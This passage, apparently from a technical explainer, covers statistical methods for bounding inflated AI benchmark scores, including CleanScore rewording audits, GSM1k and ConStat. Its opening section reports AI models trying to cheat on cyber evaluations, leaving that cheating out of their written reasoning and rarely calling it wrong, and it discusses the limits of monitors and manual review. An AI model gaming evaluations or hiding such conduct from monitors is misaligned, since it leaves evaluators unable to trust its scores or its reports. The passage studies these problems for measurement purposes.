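If the runs were independent, the 95% Wilson interval would be 11.3% to 17.5% for GPT-5.4 and 5.7% to 10.6% for Mythos Preview. The real intervals are probably wider, because each model's 475 runs probably include repeated attempts at the same tasks. AISI has a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks, which would mean five attempts at each.

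Attempts to cheat can be far more common than successes. On Cybench, CAISI found that all 14 models it examined had tried the same shortcut, some in most of their runs, and that it never worked. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, therefore reports separate tiers for suspicious behaviour, for exploits, and for exploits in runs that also passed, since only the last tier can inflate a pass rate.

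An attempt rate therefore gives an upper bound on q, while CAISI's counts give a lower bound. If AISI's monitor caught every attempt, at most 14.1% of GPT-5.4's runs were spurious passes, and possibly none were. But AISI's rates are lower bounds on attempts, so without a limit on how many attempts the monitor missed, 14.1% doesn't bound q in either direction. If the monitor missed at most half of the attempts, the upper bound on q is 28.2%.

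### What manual review does for a published score

Subtracting these rates from AISI's published scores would also be a mistake, because it would treat every attempt to cheat as successful and apply a rate from one set of runs to a score from another. For example, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level tasks in AISI's advanced suite, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Subtracting the 11.4% of runs with an attempt would wrongly lower that score to 60%.

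It would also ignore AISI's manual review. Staff read transcripts for all of AISI's published capability evaluations to check that cheating has not inflated the results. To the best of AISI's knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results without being caught. If that is right, q is zero for the published scores and they need no correction for cheating, however many times the models attempted it.

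The reviewers' misses are unlikely to be independent, because if a model finds a cheating method that they don't recognise, they may miss it in every run. This makes a clean review weaker evidence. If the reviewers had an independent 80% chance of spotting each cheating pass, the chance of missing two out of two would be 4%, and the chance of missing three out of three would be below 1%, so a clean review would be strong evidence. AISI expects its methods to become less effective as models get more capable.

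Models' own accounts do little to close this gap. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left it out too. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of it in 40% of cases, and that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning trace in 87%. A monitor that read only the reasoning would therefore have caught at most 60% of the known cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13% for Opus 4.7. Their measured attempt rates would have been no more than 7.6% and 1.2%, instead of 12.6% and 9.1%, which would have greatly exaggerated how honest Opus 4.7 was relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's monitor also reads the models' actions, which should reduce this bias. Still, anyone who corrects two models' scores for missed cheating needs a separate v for each.

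## CleanScore: bounding inflation by rewriting the questions

The bands in the earlier sections start from a rate, such as the share of tasks that leaked or the share of passes that came from cheating. Outside auditors of a closed model often have little evidence about either. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) bound the score's inflation directly. They give the model each public question in its published wording and in new wordings, and measure how much better it does on the published one. In its basic form, the method needs only the marks, not the training data or the model's internal probabilities.

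### The gap between old and new wordings

Each public question gets two new versions. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the new versions change the names, objects and sentence structure but keep the numbers, the logic and the answer. A language model drafted them, and a script checked that the numbers and the answer were unchanged.

The gap for one question is the mark on the published version minus the average mark on the two new ones. A model that passes the published version and only one of the new ones has a gap of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The average gap over all questions is Δ (delta).

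Δ alone doesn't measure inflation, because rewording can change a question's difficulty. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found an extreme case in the commonsense test HellaSwag. Models with no deliberate exposure to the test scored about 21 points higher on the original questions than on paraphrases, as large a gap as for models trained on the test. Rewording can also make a question easier. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports many cases in which a model failed the original question but passed a paraphrase, which memory of the original can't explain.

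Opoku and Banahene therefore split the gap into two parts:

Δ = τ + b

Here τ (tau) is the inflation from having seen the published wording, and b is the gap that rewording would produce anyway. CleanScore estimates b with a newly written control bank of 60 maths problems and 40 science questions, each with an original version and two rewordings. The bank stayed private until the models had answered, so no model could have memorised it, and any gap on the bank, b_C, comes from rewording alone.

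### From two gaps to an interval

Rewording may not affect the benchmark and the control bank equally. Opoku and Banahene assume that b and b_C differ by at most ρ (rho). Suppose the confidence interval for Δ runs from LΔ to UΔ and the one for b_C runs from LC to UC. Then b lies between LC − ρ and UC + ρ. Since τ = Δ − b, the lowest τ combines the lowest Δ with the highest b, and the highest τ combines the highest Δ with the lowest b:

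[LΔ − UC − ρ, UΔ − LC + ρ]

If each of the two confidence intervals has 97.5% coverage, this one has at least 95%, provided ρ is large enough.

Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, passed 82.0% of 200 GSM8K questions in the published wording and 80.3% in the new wordings. Its gap was +0.018, with a 95% margin of 0.035. The control gap was +0.008, with a margin of 0.049. Raising the confidence level to 97.5% multiplies both margins by 2.24/1.96, which gives 0.040 and 0.056. With ρ = 0.02,

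lower end = (0.018 − 0.040) − (0.008 + 0.056) − 0.02 = −0.106

upper end = (0.018 + 0.040) − (0.008 − 0.056) + 0.02 = 0.126

The published wording could therefore have lowered the score by up to 11 points or raised it by up to 13. Of the 11.6 points on each side of the midpoint, 4.0 come from the sample of benchmark questions, 5.6 from the control bank and 2.0 from ρ. More questions would reduce the first two amounts but not the third, so even with unlimited questions and the same gaps, a sensitivity band from −1 to +3 points would remain.

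If the errors in the two gaps are independent, they will rarely both be at their worst, so the interval can be shorter. Adding the variances instead of the margins gives an interval of −0.070 to +0.090. This version relies on a normal approximation for both gaps, and Opoku and Banahene do not use it with fewer than 200 control questions.

### From inflation to a score

Subtracting the inflation from 0.82 gives a corrected score between 0.694 and 0.926. This range treats 0.82 as the model's exact score on GSM8K, although it was measured on 200 of the 1,319 test questions.

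The published score minus Δ is the score on the new wordings, so the corrected score is the new-wording score plus b. This makes sampling error easy to add. The new-wording score is 0.803, with a 97.5% margin of at most 0.058, and b lies between −0.068 and +0.084, so the corrected score lies between 0.677 and 0.945.

This interval is for the model's score without the advantage of familiar wording. That score may be higher than the true score, θ, because a leak can also help the model with reworded questions, and the correction doesn't remove that help. An auditor can therefore intersect this interval with one based on contamination rates only if leaks help with the exact wording alone and, as usual, the error rates add up to no more than 5%.

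Without that assumption, only the upper end still applies to θ, and only if remembering a leaked question never hurts on the reworded version. The upper end of 0.945 adds nothing here, because the ranges for c and h already give a much lower limit. With c from 0.05 to 0.20 and h from 0.80 to 1.00, as on the 500-question test, a score of 0.82 gives a band from 0.775 to 0.813.

The 0.82 was also too low because the audit limited answers to 320 tokens, which cut off 11.3% of Phi-3-mini's. With a limit of 768 tokens, its score rose to 0.875 and its gap fell to −0.003. Qwen2.5-7B, whose answers were longer, rose from 0.71 to 0.93. For both models, the answer limit changed the score by more than any gap the audit measured.

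### How large should ρ be?

The audit data do not determine ρ. Opoku and Banahene simulated what happens when ρ is too small, using 3,000 audits with 800 questions in each bank and a true mismatch of 0.05.

| Assumed ρ | Coverage | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.5% | 9.5 points |
| 0.025 | 93.1% | 14.5 points |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 19.5 points |

With ρ = 0, the interval extends 4.75 points to either side, slightly less than the 5-point mismatch, so it misses more than half the time. With the correct ρ, coverage is well above 95% because the method adds both margins in full.

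Their main results use ρ = 0.02, which seems optimistic. People wrote the GSM8K questions, but a language model drafted the control bank, and rewording may affect the two differently. One of their reruns also suggests that 0.02 is too low. With the longer answer limit, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a gap of −0.040 on GSM8K and +0.058 on the control bank. The difference is −0.098, with a 95% interval from −0.177 to −0.020. Having seen a question should not make its published wording harder, so they attribute results like this to a mismatch larger than ρ.

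Separate rewrites of the same benchmark can also disagree. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reproduces GSM-Symbolic, an earlier benchmark that varies the names and numbers in GSM8K questions. A longer-context version of Phi-3-mini lost 4.3 points on the original study's variants and 1.3 on the reproduction's. Llama 3 8B gained 0.6 points on the original variants but lost 7.1 on the reproduction's. Some of this disagreement is sampling noise, but readers who think ρ = 0.02 is too small can substitute their own value. With ρ = 0.10, the interval for Phi-3-mini's inflation runs from −0.19 to +0.21.

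### Five models on two benchmarks

Opoku and Banahene audited five open models on 200 questions each from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the school science test. The last column of the table follows from their published gaps and margins, with ρ = 0.02. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model | Benchmark | Gap | Control gap | Inflation from the published wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
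| OLMo-2-7B | GSM8K | +1.5 | +1.7 | −17 to +16 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | GSM8K | +4.5 | 0.0 | −18 to +27 |
| Phi-3-mini | GSM8K | +1.8 | +0.8 | −11 to +13 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | −2.5 | +3.3 | −25 to +13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | −0.5 | −1.7 | −12 to +15 |
| OLMo-2-7B | ARC | +1.8 | +1.3 | −18 to +19 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | ARC | +1.5 | −8.8 | −7 to +28 |
| Phi-3-mini | ARC | −0.3 | 0.0 | −18 to +17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ARC | −0.8 | +2.5 | −19 to +13 |
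| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC | +3.3 | +2.5 | −15 to +17 |

Every interval includes zero. The intervals are 23 to 44 points wide, with an average of 33.5, mostly because the control banks are so small. For SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini on ARC, fewer than 30 of the 200 questions showed any gap, too few for the normal approximation. Bounding the benchmark gap without this approximation roughly doubles the width of those two intervals, to about 70 points.

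The estimated control gap for SmolLM2-1.7B on ARC is −8.8 points, but this estimate comes from 40 questions and has a margin of 11 points. Treating it as exact would have produced a false alarm by putting the model's inflation between 5 and 15 points.

The lack of positive findings is weak evidence against inflation. Opoku and Banahene report inflation only if the intervals for Δ and τ both exclude zero. In their simulations, this rule detected a ten-point advantage from the published wording in 5% of GSM8K audits and 11% of ARC audits. They have designed but not yet run a larger audit, with 800 GSM8K questions and 900 control questions, that should detect an advantage of that size at least 95% of the time.

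A model can also recognise a question without answering it any better. Phi-3-mini was measurably more confident in its answers to the published ARC wordings, although its accuracy was the same on the rewritten ones. With ten comparisons, that result could be due to chance. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes earlier work by Magar and Schwartz that likewise distinguishes storing a test item from using it to answer.

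### Most of a leak's effect can survive rewording

Opoku and Banahene also tested whether the audit can detect leaks they planted. They trained four small models on the published wording of 100 of the 200 GSM8K questions and used the other 100 for comparison. A leak's effect is the change in accuracy on the leaked questions minus the change on the others. They measured this effect on the published wording and on new wordings the models had never seen, and averaged four training runs per model.

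| Model | Effect on the leaked wording | Effect on unseen wordings | Difference the audit can detect | Share that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 points | 15.4 points | 8.9 points | 63% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 | 32% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 | 78% |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 | 118% |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 | 76% |

Leaking questions raised models' scores on them by an average of 25 points in the published wording and 19 points in wordings the models had never seen. An audit that compares the two wordings can detect only the 6-point difference, so it misses about 76% of the effect (95% interval 50% to 113%). For StableLM-2-1.6B, the difference was negative.

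The ARC audit had another weakness, because its rewritten questions kept the four answer options word for word. When Opoku and Banahene trained StableLM-2-1.6B on questions paired with the text of the correct option, accuracy rose by 49 points on the published questions and 51 on the rewritten ones, so the audit would have shown a gap of −2 points. Rewriting the options too still left an effect of about 20 points.

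Their first attempt at this ARC leak lowered the model's accuracy because they had leaked the letter of the correct option, while the scoring compared the options' texts. Leaking WinoGrande items in the Hubble experiment also hurt performance because the leaked format differed from the test's.

### Why there is no useful upper limit on total inflation

Let T be the total inflation on the published wording and s the share of it that carries over to new wordings. The audit measures only what does not carry over, so

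τ = (1 − s)·T

and

T = τ/(1 − s)

For Phi-3-mini on GSM8K, τ is at most 0.126. The limit on T then depends on s.

| Share that carries over (s) | Largest total inflation | Lowest true score, treating 0.82 as exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.6 points | 0.694 |
| 32% | 18.5 points | 0.635 |
| 50% | 25.2 points | 0.568 |
| 76% | 52.5 points | 0.295 |
| 100% | no limit from the audit | 0 |

The interval for s includes 100%, so the audit cannot rule out that Phi-3-mini's whole score is inflated. Suppose all of GSM8K had leaked and Phi-3-mini had gained as much as the four models did on average. Its true score would be 0.57, but the audit would measure only 6 points of inflation, which is well inside the interval.

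A larger audit would narrow the interval for τ but would still measure only the part that does not carry over. More training runs would not make s much more precise, because every run used the same 200 questions. Even a precise s for these models might not apply to Phi-3-mini, because the models are smaller than Phi-3-mini, Opoku and Banahene leaked the questions deliberately and in concentrated form, and s ranged from 32% to 118% among only four models.

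### New questions instead of new wordings

A benchmark of entirely new questions avoids much of this problem, because remembering an old question helps less with one that needs a different answer. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested models on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that people wrote to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both.

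Suppose a model scores 0.79 on GSM8K and 0.75 on GSM1k. GSM1k has 1,205 problems, so the second score has a 95% margin of error of 2.4 points. If the two sets differ in difficulty by at most 2 points for this model, its true score on GSM8K lies between 0.706 and 0.794. That interval is 9 points wide, compared with 27 for Phi-3-mini's CleanScore interval of 0.677 to 0.945. The narrower interval also accounts for inflation that survives rewording.

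The limit on the difference in difficulty plays the same role as ρ, and it is just as hard to verify. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, which suggests that GSM1k is slightly easier. But only 14 people took part, too few to show that the sets' difficulty matches to within 2 points. Zhang and colleagues describe the two sets as highly similar but not identical in distribution.

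*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) corrects for differences in difficulty between a benchmark and its substitute. It tests about 20 reference models on both and fits a curve that predicts the original score from the substitute score. A model's inflation is its actual score minus the predicted one. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on an easier substitute, and the curve predicts 37% on the original. The model actually scores 72%, so its inflation is 35 points.

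The substitute can consist of paraphrases or new questions in the same style. Dekoninck and colleagues compared the two using models they had deliberately trained on half of GSM8K, which let them measure the true inflation against the other half.

| Model and leaked version | True inflation | Estimate from paraphrases | Estimate from new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original wording | 79.4 points | 40.4 points | 82.8 points |
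| Llama 2 7B, original wording, one pass | 7.9 | 5.4 | 11.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, paraphrases | 50.4 | −6.8 | 55.7 |
| Phi-2, original wording | 36.0 | 15.0 | 41.5 |
| Phi-2, paraphrases | 20.0 | −4.1 | 22.3 |

New questions overestimated the inflation by 2 to 6 points in these cases, while paraphrases missed much or all of it. Among the GSM8K models that the paraphrase test flagged, the estimates from new questions were on average 2.28 times as large as those from paraphrases. Paraphrases therefore captured roughly 44% of the effect, which would put s at about 56%, within Opoku and Banahene's interval.

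ConStat's published limits are mostly lower limits on inflation. For Mistral 7B on GSM8K, it estimated 8.3 points of inflation, with a lower limit of 4.5, so the observed score of 39.0% corresponds to a true score of at most 34.5%. These limits are also relative to the reference models, so if every reference model had gained 5 points from leaks, the method would miss those 5 points.

Substitute questions less like the originals bring in other differences. When Dekoninck and colleagues used MathQA, another maths benchmark, as the substitute, Phi-3-mini's estimated inflation on GSM8K was 16.3 points. They suspect much of this came from the format, because MathQA requires an immediate multiple-choice answer while GSM8K lets the model write out its reasoning.

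### Later work with rewritten and new questions

Xiao and Cheng reanalysed the ConStat data to find out whether leaks change the order of models. They ranked 47 public models by their scores on paraphrased questions and got almost the same order as on the originals, with a correlation of 0.997. Leaks could have helped equally with both versions, so the ranking on new questions is better evidence, and its correlation with the original ranking was 0.972. Leaks of similar size across models would leave both rankings unchanged, so the result supports comparisons between these models but not their absolute scores.

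More recently, researchers have altered the questions in coding benchmarks. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ran both versions and found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The comparison has no control for difficulty, so these drops of 13 and 16 points could reflect harder tasks as well as memory of the old ones.

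*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) deletes, rewrites and adds noise to parts of each question. It treats any higher score on the altered questions than on the full ones as a sign that the remaining fragments triggered a memory. Such a gain may be evidence of a leak, but it does not bound how much the benchmark score is inflated.

New questions would be most useful for a model like ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K's questions together with their answers. Its observed score is 91.2%, but it falls to 17.2% if every detected leak counts as a failure, which leaves a band 74 points wide. A fresh set of 1,205 questions would have a sampling margin of at most 2.8 points. Allowing another 5 points in either direction for a difference in difficulty from GSM8K, the interval would still be less than 16 points wide. The whole interval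 could be too high if training on the leaked questions had also improved the model's answers to new questions in the same style, as happened when Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR.
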